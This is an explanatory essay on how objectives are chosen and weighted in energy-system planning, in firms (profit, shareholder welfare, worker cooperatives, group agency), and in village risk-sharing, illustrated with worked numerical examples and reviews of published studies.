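Many published studies don't say whether they use hurdle rates. DeCarolis and colleagues warn that modellers can use these rates to get the technology mix they already wanted.

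A similar problem arises when a public planner uses a private investor's discount rate. *Replacing Gas with Low-cost, Abundant Long-duration Pumped Hydro in Electricity Systems* (2025) criticises the rules for Australia's 2026 grid plan, which require a rate suited to private companies. The grid operator chose 7 per cent and also tested 3 and 10 per cent. A pumped hydro plant, which stores energy by pumping water uphill, costs a lot to build but can last for decades. A plant that costs A$1 billion and lasts 50 years has to earn about A$39 million a year at 3 per cent, A$72 million at 7 per cent and A$101 million at 10 per cent.

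The paper argues that the 7 per cent rate probably penalises such plants unfairly, because governments own the two large ones under development, Snowy 2.0 and Borumba. This is a fair criticism if the rate is meant to help predict who will build what. It doesn't show that 3 per cent is right, because public ownership shifts the risk of a failed project to taxpayers without removing it.

### Four ways to add an objective

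Suppose a country has three possible energy plans and has to choose one of them whole.

| Plan | Cost | Emissions | Cost with a carbon price of 0.1 | Cost with a carbon price of 0.5 | Cost with a carbon price of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 100 | 50 | 105 | 125 | 150 |
| Mixed | 104 | 30 | 107 | 119 | 134 |
| Clean | 120 | 10 | 121 | 125 | 130 |

A planner who minimises cost alone chooses Gas. The planner can include emissions by giving them a price. Moving from Gas to Mixed costs 4 and avoids 20 units of emissions, so Mixed becomes cheapest when the price rises above 0.2 per unit. Moving from Mixed to Clean costs another 16 and avoids another 20 units, so Clean becomes cheapest above 0.8.

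The planner can instead cap emissions. If they can't exceed 40, Gas is ruled out and Mixed is the cheapest plan left. A carbon price of 0.4 gives the same result, but not if the cost of Mixed rises to 112. The planner with the price then goes back to Gas and emissions return to 50, while the planner with the cap stays with Mixed and pays the extra 8. At that cost, no carbon price would make Mixed the cheapest plan, because Gas is cheaper below 0.5 and Clean is cheaper above it.

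Another method is to score each plan on cost and emissions and weight the two scores, much as goal programming weights a farm's missed targets. On each measure, the best of the three plans scores 0 and the worst scores 1. With the original costs, Mixed scores 0.2 on cost and 0.5 on emissions. It has the lowest weighted total if emissions get between about 29 and 62 per cent of the weight. Equal weights treat the whole range of emissions, 40 units, as being worth the whole range of costs, 20, which amounts to a carbon price of 0.5.

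The planner can also report the frontier instead of choosing a plan. The frontier is the set of plans that nobody can improve on one objective without doing worse on another. It includes all three plans here, but would exclude a plan with a cost of 110 and emissions of 35, because Mixed is both cheaper and cleaner. The reader can then see that avoiding the first 20 units of emissions costs 0.2 per unit and avoiding the next 20 costs 0.8 per unit, and decide whether each reduction is worth paying for.

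These methods also work for social objectives. A planner could put a price on each household that can't afford adequate heating, limit the number of such households, give the number a weight, or show how much it would cost to reduce it.

### Plans that cost slightly more

Cost estimates for the next thirty years are rarely accurate to within 5 per cent, so there is little reason to reject Mixed just because it costs 4 per cent more than Gas. Modellers can search for such near-optimal plans by first finding the lowest possible cost, f*, and then solving

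minimise Σ wᵢxᵢ subject to f(x) ≤ (1 + ε)f*.

Here f(x) is the cost of a plan, each xᵢ is the amount of one technology, and ε is the extra cost the modeller allows. The weights w only direct the search. For example, to find a plan with as little gas as possible, the modeller sets the weight on gas to 1 and the others to 0. Repeating this with different weights produces a varied set of plans.

If ε is 5 per cent, the limit in the example is 105, so the search keeps Gas and Mixed. At 3 per cent only Gas remains, and at 20 per cent all three plans do. Choosing ε therefore means judging how much extra cost is worth considering. The search can reveal attractive plans that minimising the modeller's objective would miss, but it doesn't rank them.

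In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) asked the people affected to do the ranking. They studied Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, which uses about as much energy as 12,000 households and aims to eliminate its emissions by 2045. They interviewed 16 people, including university managers, building staff, student and staff representatives, energy suppliers, outside experts and a member of a climate group. The interviews produced eleven objectives, ranging from running costs and land use to the number of lorries delivering fuel to the campus.

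The researchers then used these objectives to guide a search for plans costing up to 30 per cent more than the cheapest. The search produced 691 plans, including the cheapest. Twelve of the original participants came back to give their preferences. Two of them answered jointly, so there were eleven sets of answers.

The researchers obtained the weights with the "swing" method. Each participant imagines a plan with the worst value among the 691 plans on every objective, then chooses the objective they would most like to improve from its worst value to its best. That improvement gets 100 points, and the participant scores the other improvements relative to it. Each objective's weight is its share of the total points.

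Most participants gave economic performance the highest weight, but they largely rejected simply adding up weighted scores. Suppose two objectives have equal weight, and one plan scores 1 and 0.1 while another scores 0.5 on both. Adding the weighted scores puts the first plan ahead, 0.55 to 0.5. Bergup and colleagues used a formula that penalises very poor scores, which puts the second plan ahead, 0.5 to about 0.36.

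The cheapest plan ranked between about 50th and 200th for each participant. No plan was in everyone's top 10 per cent, but all the plans in those top groups made full use of deep geothermal heat and waste heat from the university's data centre. Participants disagreed mainly about heat pumps and boilers that burn wood pellets or biomethane. The university could therefore start on the geothermal plant and the data centre's heat while people debate the rest.

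The researchers conclude that people seem willing to pay more for other benefits. That is plausible, but the participants were answering interview questions and didn't have to pay for the plans they preferred. The model also left out the supply's technical reliability, which several participants considered important. Two student representatives spoke for 37,600 students. The energy suppliers helped choose the objectives but didn't assign weights to them.

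### Who gets the turbines

The Bochum study is unusual in asking people for their objectives before looking for plans. *Modelling social aspects of the energy transition* (Krumm, Süsser and Blechinger, 2022) reviews studies that used open models from two European research projects. In these studies, social aspects mostly appeared as assumptions the modeller supplied beforehand or in the discussion of the results. Only agent-based models, which simulate many separate decision-makers, represented differences between people.

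In *Modelling energy justice*, Sundaram, Huang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 63 studies of local and regional energy decisions. Most of the work on fairness concerned who gets the costs and benefits, especially in optimisation models. Some modellers limited the number of wind turbines in scenic places. Others used the Gini coefficient to measure how evenly a plan spreads turbines and solar farms between regions. The coefficient is 0 when every region has the same amount and close to 1 when one region has nearly everything.

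An even spread isn't necessarily fair, because a turbine may bring rent to one village and only noise to another, and the Gini coefficient is the same in both cases. In one study in the review, Martin Drechsler and colleagues showed people different maps of where turbines could go and asked which they preferred. This at least tests whether residents want the kind of equality the modeller measured.

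Fairness in decision-making received less attention, and most studies reduced it to whether stakeholders took part. Few considered whether the process respected groups that are usually ignored. Sundaram and colleagues argue that much of the unfairness arises before modelling begins, when funders choose the question and researchers decide whom to invite. Adding a Gini coefficient to the model later can't correct this.

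### Arbitrary weights

Adding objectives also gives the modeller more discretion. In the three-plan example, a modeller who weights cost and emissions equally can still get any of the three plans by changing how the two are scaled.

| How the modeller combines cost and emissions | Gas | Mixed | Clean | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the two numbers | 150 | 134 | 130 | Clean |
| Does the same, but measures emissions in units ten times as large | 105 | 107 | 121 | Gas |
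| Scales both from 0 (best) to 1 (worst) and takes the average | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 | Mixed |
| Does the same after adding a plan with cost 200 and emissions 5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.16 | Clean |

In the last row, adding a very expensive plan changes which plan is best, even though the expensive plan is not chosen. The added plan stretches the cost scale, so the cost difference of 16 between Mixed and Clean now looks small.

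Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, finds this problem in a much larger example, a simulated economy that compares a central planner with two kinds of market. The simulation scores each on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet needs, inequality, pollution, violations of rights and administrative cost, and adds up the weighted scores. To avoid favouring one set of values, it draws the weights at random 25 times, and the planner has the lowest total loss every time.

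Fernández Salguero objects that random weights don't make the scales comparable. If unmet need can vary from 0 to 1 and pollution only from 0.4 to 0.5, unmet need will usually dominate the total even if the two weights are equal on average. The scores also contained errors that favoured the planner and that no choice of weights can correct. The program set the planner's violations of rights to zero in advance, and about 40 per cent of the sectors in a typical simulated market had no firms.

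A planner who minimises only cost still exercises discretion, by giving every other objective a weight of zero and by choosing a discount rate. Lund, Arler and colleagues (2017) argue in *Simulation versus Optimisation* that results at 0 and 8 per cent can differ so much that the rest of the calculation hardly matters. Modellers usually test a narrower range, which they justify by citing a textbook. The objection that multiple objectives require discretion is therefore a better argument for showing how the result depends on the weights than for considering only cost.

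Fernández Salguero recommends reporting which weights make each option best, instead of averaging over random weights. For the three energy plans, that means publishing the two carbon prices, 0.2 and 0.8, at which the best plan changes. Someone who thinks a unit of emissions does between 0.3 and 0.6 of damage can then choose Mixed without settling on an exact figure. Reporting the weights is harder with eleven objectives, because most plans will be better than any given rival on at least one of them. Bergup and colleagues mention an earlier study in which participants found a large set of alternatives difficult to interpret.

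Fernández Salguero also suggests treating rights as constraints. In a weighted sum, a large enough saving can outweigh any violation of rights. With a constraint, a planner can first reject any plan that would leave some homes without heat in winter, then compare the costs of the rest. This makes sense for basic heating, but less for an unspoilt view, which many people would give up for a low enough electricity bill. Somebody still has to decide what counts as a right and where to set the limit.

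Asking people openly for their weights deals with the problem of units, because the swing method asks about specific improvements. A participant can say whether it matters more to cut emissions from 50 to 10 or cost from 120 to 100. If someone adds the plan that costs 200, the participant should give cost a higher weight, because its range is now five times as large. Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found in 1993 that people adjust their weights too little when the range changes. Researchers should therefore remove absurd plans before asking for weights, and check whether the ranking changes when they remove a few more.

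### Public debate instead of a better objective function

Some critics would leave social preferences out of the model. Lund and colleagues argue that a single optimal plan can reduce politicians to administrators and citizens to consumers. If the plan is treated as the right answer, anyone who still disagrees appears irrational. Lund and colleagues cite Denmark's Economic Council, which used economic analysis to conclude that the country's renewable energy policy of the 1990s should never have gone ahead.

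Lund and colleagues prefer simulation models, in which the user designs several energy systems and the computer works out the cost, fuel use and emissions of each. Politicians and citizens then compare the results without converting everything into money. Lund and colleagues accept that this approach isn't neutral either, because somebody has to decide which consequences to calculate.

Göke and colleagues also want broad public participation instead of attempts to simulate social preferences in engineering models. They point out that an energy plan can influence the future it describes. In the 1970s, France expanded nuclear power partly because prominent forecasts showed rapidly growing demand for electricity. The reasoning behind the forecasts proved wrong, but the state power company then promoted electric heating, which helped create the predicted demand. People who make such forecasts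 are in effect choosing for the public, so the public has good reason to want a say in them.

Modellers may claim less certainty than the word "optimal" suggests. For *What do energy modellers know?*, Silvast, Laes and colleagues interviewed 40 energy modellers at British universities. The interviewees saw long-term planning models as more tentative than models of how a network operates, and as a way to explore possible futures.

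Public debate can deal with objections that nobody thought to include in the model, but it needs the model's results. Without those results, the people in Bochum couldn't have known how much heat a geothermal plant would supply or what it would cost. Debate also favours people with the time and confidence to take part. Future generations and people in other countries can't take part, which is a reason to keep a cap on emissions in the model even if local people decide everything else.

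## A firm: profit, the wider aims of its owners, and worker control

An energy planner looks for the cheapest supply for a whole country, but the companies that build the power stations have owners who want a return. Textbooks usually use profit as a firm's objective function. The defence is that all the owners would want the firm to maximise profit, even if their tastes differ.

### Why owners with different tastes can agree

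Leo and Mia each own half of a company that has £100 in cash. It can pay the money out now or buy a machine that will bring in £132 next year. Leo wants to spend now and Mia is saving for her retirement, so we might expect them to disagree.

Suppose both can borrow and lend at 10 per cent. If the company buys the machine, each will receive £66 next year. Leo can borrow £60 against that today, which is more than the £50 he would get from a payout. Mia will have £66 next year, whereas lending out a £50 payout would give her £55. Both want the machine because it raises the company's value today from £100 to £120.

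Irving Fisher set out this reasoning in *The Theory of Interest* (1930), and economists call it the separation result. The firm chooses the plan with the highest market value, and each owner separately decides when and how to spend the money. A farm family with access to good markets can also maximise profit first and then choose its food.

The result depends on those markets. If Leo could borrow only at 40 per cent and couldn't sell his shares, £66 next year would be worth about £47 to him today, and he would vote for the payout.

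The firm must also be too small to affect the prices its owners face. Grossman and Stiglitz (1977) explain in *On Value Maximization and Alternative Objectives of the Firm* that a rise in its value then just gives every owner a bigger budget. They imagine a country's only carmaker, which has to paint all its cars blue or all of them pink. Blue is more profitable, but a shareholder who badly wants a pink car may vote for pink. Hart and Zingales (2017) note in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* that a General Motors shareholder who is about to buy a car may want lower car prices, and one who works there may want higher wages.

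### When the future has no market price

Profit is the market value of a firm's future output minus the cost of its present inputs. If the output is uncertain, calculating its market value requires a price for money in each possible future. Markets are complete when people can buy and sell money for every such future, for example through insurance. In *Shareholder Unanimity*, a survey of fifty years of research, Zierhut and Hara (2025) explain that profit is not well defined when markets are incomplete.

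Suppose Leo and Mia's company could reorganise to earn £10 more in a dry year and £10 less in a wet one. If anyone can buy a promise of £1 in a dry year for 40p and a promise of £1 in a wet year for 60p, the change lowers the company's value by £2. Even an owner who fears dry years would reject it, because they could buy the same protection more cheaply themselves.

Now suppose nobody sells such promises, so no market price can settle whether the change would raise the company's value. Leo also runs an umbrella shop that does badly in dry years, so he values £1 in a dry year at 70p today and £1 in a wet year at 30p. Mia sells ice cream and values them the other way round. Leo therefore thinks the change would add £4 to the company's value, while Mia thinks it would take £4 away.

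*A Theory of Competitive Equilibrium in Stock Market Economies* (Hart and Grossman, 1979) proposed that a firm should maximise the sum of its shareholders' valuations, weighted by their original shareholdings. For example, Leo and Mia own a company, and Leo favours a change that Mia opposes. If Leo owns 60 per cent, he gains £2.40 from the change and Mia loses £1.60, so the company makes the change. Leo could pay Mia £2 and leave them both better off. If Leo owns 40 per cent, he gains £1.60 and Mia loses £2.40, so the company does not make the change. The firm's objective depends on who holds the shares, much as Negishi weights depend on who has the income.

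Under this rule, shareholders use their personal valuations to guess how the share price would respond to a new plan, and they may guess wrong. Zierhut and Hara cite an example by Egbert and Hildegard Dierker in which a different plan, with suitable payments between the original shareholders, would make all of them better off.

Owners can also disagree because some are about to sell. Those who are selling care mostly about today's share price, while those who are staying also care about when the shares will pay out. Grossman and Stiglitz show that these disagreements disappear if two conditions both hold. Any new pattern of output must be a combination of patterns that other firms already offer, and shareholders must expect a firm that raises its output by a tenth in every possible future to become a tenth more valuable.

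Those conditions are strict, but shareholders can partly agree without them. Oliver Hart found in 1979 that in a sufficiently large economy, and under some further assumptions, a firm's original shareholders all want it to maximise its market value, though they may disagree about which plan would do so. For a small firm that makes something ordinary, profit is probably a reasonable summary of what its owners want from it as investors.

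### Profit and harm to other people

The separation result also assumes that owners want only money from the firm. Milton Friedman wrote in 1970 that executives should follow the owners' wishes, which would usually mean earning as much as they could within the law and "ethical custom". Hart and Zingales agree that executives should follow those wishes, but think Friedman was wrong about what they are. Some people pay more for free-range chicken or an electric car because they care about the effects of what they buy. They may want the companies they own to consider the effects of what they do, too.

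In one of Hart and Zingales's examples, a company can operate in a dirty way or a clean way.

| | Profit | Harm to others | Profit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty | $150 | $60 | $90 |
| Clean | $100 | $0 | $100 |

Let λ be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a shareholder gives to a dollar of harm to others compared with a dollar of profit. The shareholder votes for the clean method if

100 > 150 − 60λ,

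which means that λ must be above 5/6.

Friedman would say that the company should earn the $150 and let shareholders who care about the harm spend their own money on it. This works if the harm is cheap to undo. If a clean-up costs $40, the dirty method still leaves $110, compared with $100 from the clean method. But if the clean-up costs $70, it is cheaper for the company to avoid the harm by giving up $50 of profit. Hart and Zingales think such cases are common. They mention Walmart's sales of high-capacity gun magazines, where shareholders worried about mass killings might achieve more by ending the sales than by donating their dividends to gun control.

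Gifts to charity are different, because shareholders can usually make them just as well as the company can. If giving up $50 of profit does exactly $50 of good, no shareholder with λ below 1 votes for it, so Friedman's conclusion holds in this case.

Hart and Zingales assume that shareholders feel responsible for harm only in proportion to their shareholding, which strongly affects how they vote. Someone who owns a thousandth of the company gives up 5 cents by voting for the clean method. If she counted all $60 of harm instead of her 6 cents' worth, she would vote for the clean method even if she cared about other people's losses only a thousandth as much as her own.

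They also suggest letting shareholders vote on company policy, but a vote doesn't necessarily maximise shareholders' welfare. Suppose holders of 51 per cent of the shares have a λ of 0.9 and the rest have a λ of 0. On the scale of the whole company, both groups value the clean method at $100, but the majority values the dirty one at 150 − 54 = $96 and the minority values it at $150. The clean method wins the vote, even though the average valuation, weighted by shareholding, is higher for the dirty one, at about $122.

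Takeovers can make a company dirty even if most of its shareholders want it to be clean. Suppose a company is worth $100 if it is clean and $150 if it is dirty. A bidder who cares only about money offers $120 and announces that anyone who refuses will have to sell later for $110. Each small shareholder knows that their own decision won't affect the result, so they all sell, and the bidder switches to the dirty method and gains $30. Nobody profits from the reverse, because a bidder would have to pay $150 for a dirty company that is worth only $100 once it is clean. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift". They add that American takeover law and companies' own defences now make such bids much harder.

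### Replies from Friedman's defenders

The usual reply is that preventing harm is the government's job. A tax equal to the harm would make the dirty method worth $90 to the company, which would then choose the clean one without consulting its shareholders. Hart and Zingales answer that governments often fail to act, and that some goals, such as treating workers with dignity, are hard to write into a regulation.

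Where a tax is feasible, it has a clear advantage over a shareholder vote. People who breathe the company's smoke but own no shares count in the vote only as far as shareholders care about them. If every shareholder has a λ of 0.8, the company stays dirty even though the harm outweighs the extra profit by $10. Maximising shareholder welfare can therefore be far from maximising social welfare, especially as rich people own most shares.

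A rival may also do the damage anyway. If a clean company has higher costs and loses its customers to a dirty one, its shareholders have given up their profit for nothing. Hart and Zingales raise this difficulty but do not resolve it.

Others worry that a manager who wants a pleasant life can describe almost any expense as ethical, whereas a fall in profit is easy to see. Hart and Zingales accept that this worry is legitimate. Requiring managers to put such decisions to a shareholder vote would help, though managers usually know more than shareholders about what each choice would cost.

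### People who depend on the firm but don't own it

According to stakeholder theory, which the philosopher R. Edward Freeman popularised in the 1980s, managers should consider everyone with a stake in the company, including workers, customers, suppliers and neighbours. In 2015 the drug company Turing raised the price of Daraprim, which treats a parasitic infection, about fifty-fold. In Hart and Zingales's theory, the increase is a problem if it troubles the shareholders, while a stakeholder theorist would object because of its effect on patients.

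There is also an economic argument for protecting stakeholders. Suppose a technician can learn to run a machine that only one company owns. Learning takes time and effort that she values at £20,000, and her skill would bring the company £50,000. The company promises her £30,000 of that. But her skill is worthless anywhere else, so once she is trained the company could break its promise and pay her nothing extra. If she expects this, she won't train, and together they lose a gain of £30,000. She might trust a company whose directors have to consider employees' interests as well as profit.

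Friedman's defenders can reply that a company often has a financial reason to keep its word if it wants to train more people later. That reason disappears if the company is about to close or a new owner plans to sell it off. Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers argued in 1988 that some hostile takeovers were profitable because the new owners could break promises that earlier managers had made to employees.

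Michael Jensen defended value maximisation in 2001, arguing that it makes the best use of society's resources. According to the textbook chapter *Is Shareholder Value Maximization the Right Objective?*, perhaps the most controversial part of the case is the claim that value maximisation also serves stakeholders fairly. Jensen accepted that his conclusion fails where there are externalities or monopolies. He also argued that managers told to serve several groups, with no rule for weighing one group's gains against another's losses, have no usable objective and can't be held to account.

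Jensen's second point is a strong objection to telling managers only to "balance" everyone's interests, but a weaker one to giving them a specific duty, such as keeping a promise about pay or staying below a pollution limit. A company can treat these duties as constraints and maximise its value within them, which is all the technician needs.

### How investors vote when asked

Hart and Zingales observe in *The New Corporate Governance* that shareholders increasingly press companies for environmental and social changes that may lower their market value. But most people own shares through funds, whose managers normally cast the votes. The American fund manager Vanguard has begun letting investors choose a voting policy for their part of a fund.

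About 40,000 investors took part in 2024. Vanguard reports that 43 per cent chose Vanguard's own policy, 30.3 per cent chose to vote with each company's board, 24.4 per cent chose a policy focused on environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues, and 2.3 per cent chose not to vote. In 2025 the share choosing the ESG policy fell to 17.6 per cent, although the share choosing something other than Vanguard's own policy rose to 65 per cent. Younger investors were much more likely than older ones to choose an ESG policy, and women were much more likely than men, according to ESG Today's *Vanguard Finds ESG Voting Policy by Far the Most Popular Choice*.

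These results don't support the idea that most investors want companies to put social aims first. We also can't infer investors' λ from them, because each policy covers thousands of votes on matters such as executive pay, and nobody told investors how much profit a policy would cost them. Participants may also not be typical investors. More than 82,000 people took part in 2025, but that is fewer than one in 250 of the nearly 22 million who, according to Vanguard's *Investor Choice*, could take part by 2026.

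A Dutch pension fund asked its members a more direct question. Rob Bauer, Tobias Ruof and Paul Smeets found that about two-thirds of respondents wanted the fund to do more to press companies on sustainability, and many of them wanted this even though they expected lower returns. This is better evidence that some investors will give up money for other aims, but again only some members responded.

Hart, Landemore and Zingales (2026), in *How to Implement Shareholder Democracy*, doubt that passing votes on to individual investors is enough. They propose a randomly selected assembly of a fund's investors to decide, or recommend, how the fund should vote on environmental and social questions. Random selection would reduce the bias towards people who volunteer, and members would have a reason to study the question, but people who own no shares would still be excluded.

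### Ward's worker-run firm

If the workers own the firm, they may want to maximise something other than total profit. In 1958 Benjamin Ward modelled a firm, based on those in Yugoslavia, whose members share its income equally and try to maximise income per member.

Suppose L members produce √L units of output, each unit sells for a price p, and the firm has a fixed cost of 50. The members

maximise (p√L − 50) / L.

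The best membership is (100/p)². The table compares this firm with one that maximises profit and pays each worker a wage of 0.5.

| Price | Members of worker-run firm | Income per member | Workers in profit-maximising firm | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 12.5 | 64 | 0.78 | 156 | 0.50 |

When the price rises, the profit-maximising firm hires more people and its output grows from 10 to 12.5, while the worker-run firm shrinks and its output falls to 8. With 100 members and the higher price, each member of the worker-run firm receives 0.75, but the last one adds only about 0.63 to the firm's income, so the others gain if that person leaves. Oddly, a higher fixed cost makes the worker-run firm larger. If the fixed cost rises from 50 to 60 while the price stays at 10, the best membership grows to 144, because more members can share the cost.

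Ward's result requires members to vote their colleagues out of a job for a very small gain. Expelling 36 of the 100 members raises the income of those who stay only from 0.75 to 0.78. If the 36 can earn 0.5 elsewhere, they lose 9 in total, while the remaining 64 gain 2. A member who didn't know who would be expelled would vote against the plan, because their expected income would fall from 0.75 to 0.68. *On some alleged ‘problems’* (2018) criticises the assumption that a firm can expel a minority of its members at will, and argues that the standard model defines a worker-run firm by what it maximises and ignores the members' rights.

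Even if members can't expel anyone, by Ward's reasoning they would do better to hire newcomers than to admit them as equals. If the 100 members took on 56 employees at a wage of 0.5, each member would receive 0.78, the same as after the expulsions. A successful cooperative could therefore gradually turn into an ordinary firm whose owners also work there. Charging newcomers for membership would avoid this. A new member adds about 0.62 to the firm's income, more than the 0.5 they could earn elsewhere, so some fee would benefit both sides.

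### What real cooperatives do

Cooperatives seldom behave as Ward's model predicts. Ben Craig and John Pencavel compared worker-owned plywood mills in the American north-west with conventional mills. When prices changed, the cooperatives mostly adjusted their members' pay, while the conventional mills adjusted employment more. They found no clear sign that the cooperatives shrank when prices rose.

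Gabriel Burdín and Andrés Dean reached a similar conclusion after comparing worker cooperatives with conventional firms in Uruguay over a period that included a severe economic crisis. Their estimates suggest that the cooperatives cared about keeping people in work as well as about income per worker. An objective function with both aims fits this behaviour better than Ward's does, although rules against dismissing members could produce the same behaviour.

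*The Performance of Workers Cooperatives* reviews another prediction, that cooperatives eventually fail because they invest too little or turn into conventional firms. Suppose a machine costs a member £100 in lost income and returns £20 a year for ten years. A member who will retire in three years gets back only £60, so she votes against it. An ordinary shareholder can sell her shares at a price that includes the later returns, which is why separation works for her. Members of the plywood cooperatives could also sell their shares, but many other cooperatives don't allow it.

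The prediction of failure hasn't held up well. Burdín found that Uruguayan cooperatives were about 29 per cent less likely to close in a given period than comparable conventional firms. Workers may start cooperatives mainly where cooperatives are likely to succeed, so this finding doesn't show that converting an ordinary firm would make it last longer. Uruguayan law also limits how many non-members a cooperative can employ, which makes it harder for a cooperative to turn into a conventional firm.

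### A decision that no member supports

So far, a firm's objective has come from its owners' preferences. Pettit (2003) argues in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that some organisations form judgements we can't derive so simply from their members' views.

In his example, the employees who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a device that protects them from electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Three members, here called Nora, Omar and Priya, disagree about whether these conditions are met.

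| | Serious danger? | Device works? | Loss bearable? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Omar | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Priya | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each premise, but all three members reject the conclusion that they should give up the pay rise. They keep the rise if they vote on the conclusion, but give it up if they vote on each premise and accept what follows. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma.

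In 2002, Christian List and Pettit proved a general theorem similar to Arrow's, but about judgements instead of rankings. It shows that no voting rule can meet four conditions when the questions are logically connected. *Eliminating Group Agency* (Moen, 2021) sets out these conditions. The rule should work for any consistent views the members might have, give complete and consistent answers, count everyone equally, and settle each question in the same way, using only the members' views on that question.

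The employees could require a majority of more than three-quarters on every question, which in a group of three means unanimity. They would then reject the pay cut but have no agreed view on any of the premises. This outcome is consistent, but List and Pettit think such a rule would too often leave groups unable to decide.

### Group agents

Pettit argues that organisations with a lasting purpose can't avoid the dilemma. A political party may promise in March not to raise taxes and in June to increase defence spending. In September its members may vote to increase other spending as well, even though each member has been consistent. If the party accepts all three results, nobody can take its programme seriously. It therefore has to let its earlier decisions limit its later ones, and can end up with a policy that most of its members reject.

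Pettit concludes that such a group is an agent in its own right because it has aims, forms judgements that fit together over time and acts on them, which he thinks is all that agency requires. This conflicts with the philosopher Anthony Quinton's view that saying a group believes something is just a way of saying that all or most of its members do. Pettit doesn't claim that the group could exist without its members or that it has a mysterious shared consciousness.

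Moen replies that the argument assumes members vote sincerely. Nora thinks the device is useless and wants to keep her pay rise. If she knows that the company will decide by the votes on the premises, she can vote that the danger isn't serious. Only Priya then votes that it is serious, so the company keeps the rise. Under either procedure, members can keep the rise if they care most about the conclusion, or give it up if they care most about the reasons. To predict the decision, we need to know what the members want and how they expect each other to vote.

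This is a good objection to treating the company as a black box, but it applies to some groups more than others. Nora has to know how the others will vote. The party members in March could hardly have known which vote in September their decision would affect. Once a company has committed itself, an outsider may predict its behaviour better from its published decisions than from a survey of its members.

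Even if Pettit is right, it doesn't follow that a company has a welfare of its own. A planner who added the company's "utility" to that of its owners would count the same profits twice. The company's decision also doesn't show what is good for the three members. If the majority is right about the danger and the device, Omar and Nora have each made a factual mistake that pooling the members' judgements has corrected. But Priya probably knows better than her colleagues whether she can afford to lose the pay rise.

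### Charities and public bodies

A charity has a mandate instead of owners. Nobody can take its surplus and spend it on their own aims, so the separation result doesn't imply that it should maximise profit. If every trustee of a charity for homeless people in Leeds thought malaria nets would do more good, they still couldn't simply spend the money on nets. Their preferences are supposed to affect only how they carry out the mandate.

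Public bodies are in a similar position. Pettit includes them, along with trusts, among the groups that must base their decisions on particular considerations. Suppose a pensions office must pay everyone who is over 66 and has lived in the country for ten years. Its officials have to decide whether an applicant meets each condition and accept what follows; they can't vote on whether the applicant deserves the money. The applicant can challenge their reasons.

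Without owners, the people in charge also face less pressure. Hart and Zingales note that the founder of a charitable foundation can appoint a like-minded board and let its members choose their successors. They think this usually keeps the foundation faithful to its founder's wishes, with exceptions such as the Ford Foundation. This arrangement works less well in a business, where shareholders need to be able to remove incompetent managers.

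A mandate rarely provides a complete objective function. The Leeds charity could relieve homelessness with the same budget by housing either 25 people who need only a deposit or 10 who also need treatment for addiction. If the trustees choose the first plan because it houses more people, they give each person housed the same weight, however much worse off the 10 would be without help.

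## A village: testing whether a community acts as one

Unlike a company or a charity, a village has no owners or mandate to set its aim, and its families may never have agreed on one. Governments and aid agencies still talk about what "the community" wants. Economists can test part of the idea that a village has a common aim by looking at what a family eats after its own harvest fails.

### Sharing the harvest

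Ravi, Sita and Tara each head a farming family. Suppose a planner divides the village's food every year to

maximise λ_R u(c_R) + λ_S u(c_S) + λ_T u(c_T) subject to c_R + c_S + c_T = C,

where each c is a family's consumption, C is the total available and the λs are fixed welfare weights. If a kilo of grain added more to the weighted sum in Sita's house than in Ravi's, the planner would move it there. At the best division, λᵢu′(cᵢ) is therefore the same for every family, where u′ is marginal utility.

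Only the total harvest enters this problem, so a family's own crop failure affects its meals only by making the whole village poorer. With logarithmic utility, u′ is 1/c, so each family gets a fixed share of the total. The table uses weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| | Ravi | Sita | Tara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year: harvest and consumption | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| Second year: harvest | 10 | 40 | 30 | 80 |
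| Second year: consumption with efficient sharing | 40 | 24 | 16 | 80 |
| Second year: consumption without sharing | 10 | 40 | 30 | 80 |

Ravi's harvest falls by 80 per cent, but with efficient sharing his consumption falls by 20 per cent, the same as everyone else's. Economists test for this pattern with a regression such as

Δln cᵢ = a + bΔln C + zΔln yᵢ,

where y is the family's own income and Δ is the change from one year to the next. Efficient sharing implies that b is 1 and z is 0. If every family lives on its own harvest, b is 0 and z is 1. Many studies use amounts of money instead of logarithms, and z is then the extra consumption that goes with one more rupee of the family's own income.

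The weights don't appear in the regression. They are the same in both years, so they cancel out when the economist takes the difference.

### Three villages in southern India

The best-known version of this test is Townsend's *Risk and Insurance in Village India* (1994). It uses data from ICRISAT, an agricultural research institute that surveyed 40 households in each of three villages (Aurepalle, Shirapur and Kanzara) from 1975 to 1984. Farming there was risky. The profit from castor, the main cash crop in Aurepalle, had a standard deviation as large as its average. But households grew different crops on different soils, so their incomes often didn't fall at the same time, and they had a lot to gain from sharing risk.

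Townsend statistically rejected perfect sharing, but the villages came fairly close to it. For total income and crop profits, the estimates of z were at most 0.14 and typically about 0.05, so an extra 100 rupees of a family's own income typically went with about 5 rupees of extra consumption. Sickness and unemployment had little measurable effect. Separate estimates for landless households and farmers gave weaker evidence of sharing.

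| Village | Households | Extra consumption per extra rupee of village average consumption | Extra consumption per extra rupee of own income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurepalle | Landless | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Aurepalle | Farmers | 1.05 | 0.04 |
| Shirapur | Landless | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Shirapur | Farmers | 1.07 | 0.09 |
| Kanzara | Landless | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| Kanzara | Farmers | 1.13 | 0.09 |

When a landless family in Aurepalle lost 100 rupees of income, it cut its consumption by about 36 rupees, while a farming family that lost the same amount cut consumption by 4 rupees. The difference was small in the other two villages.

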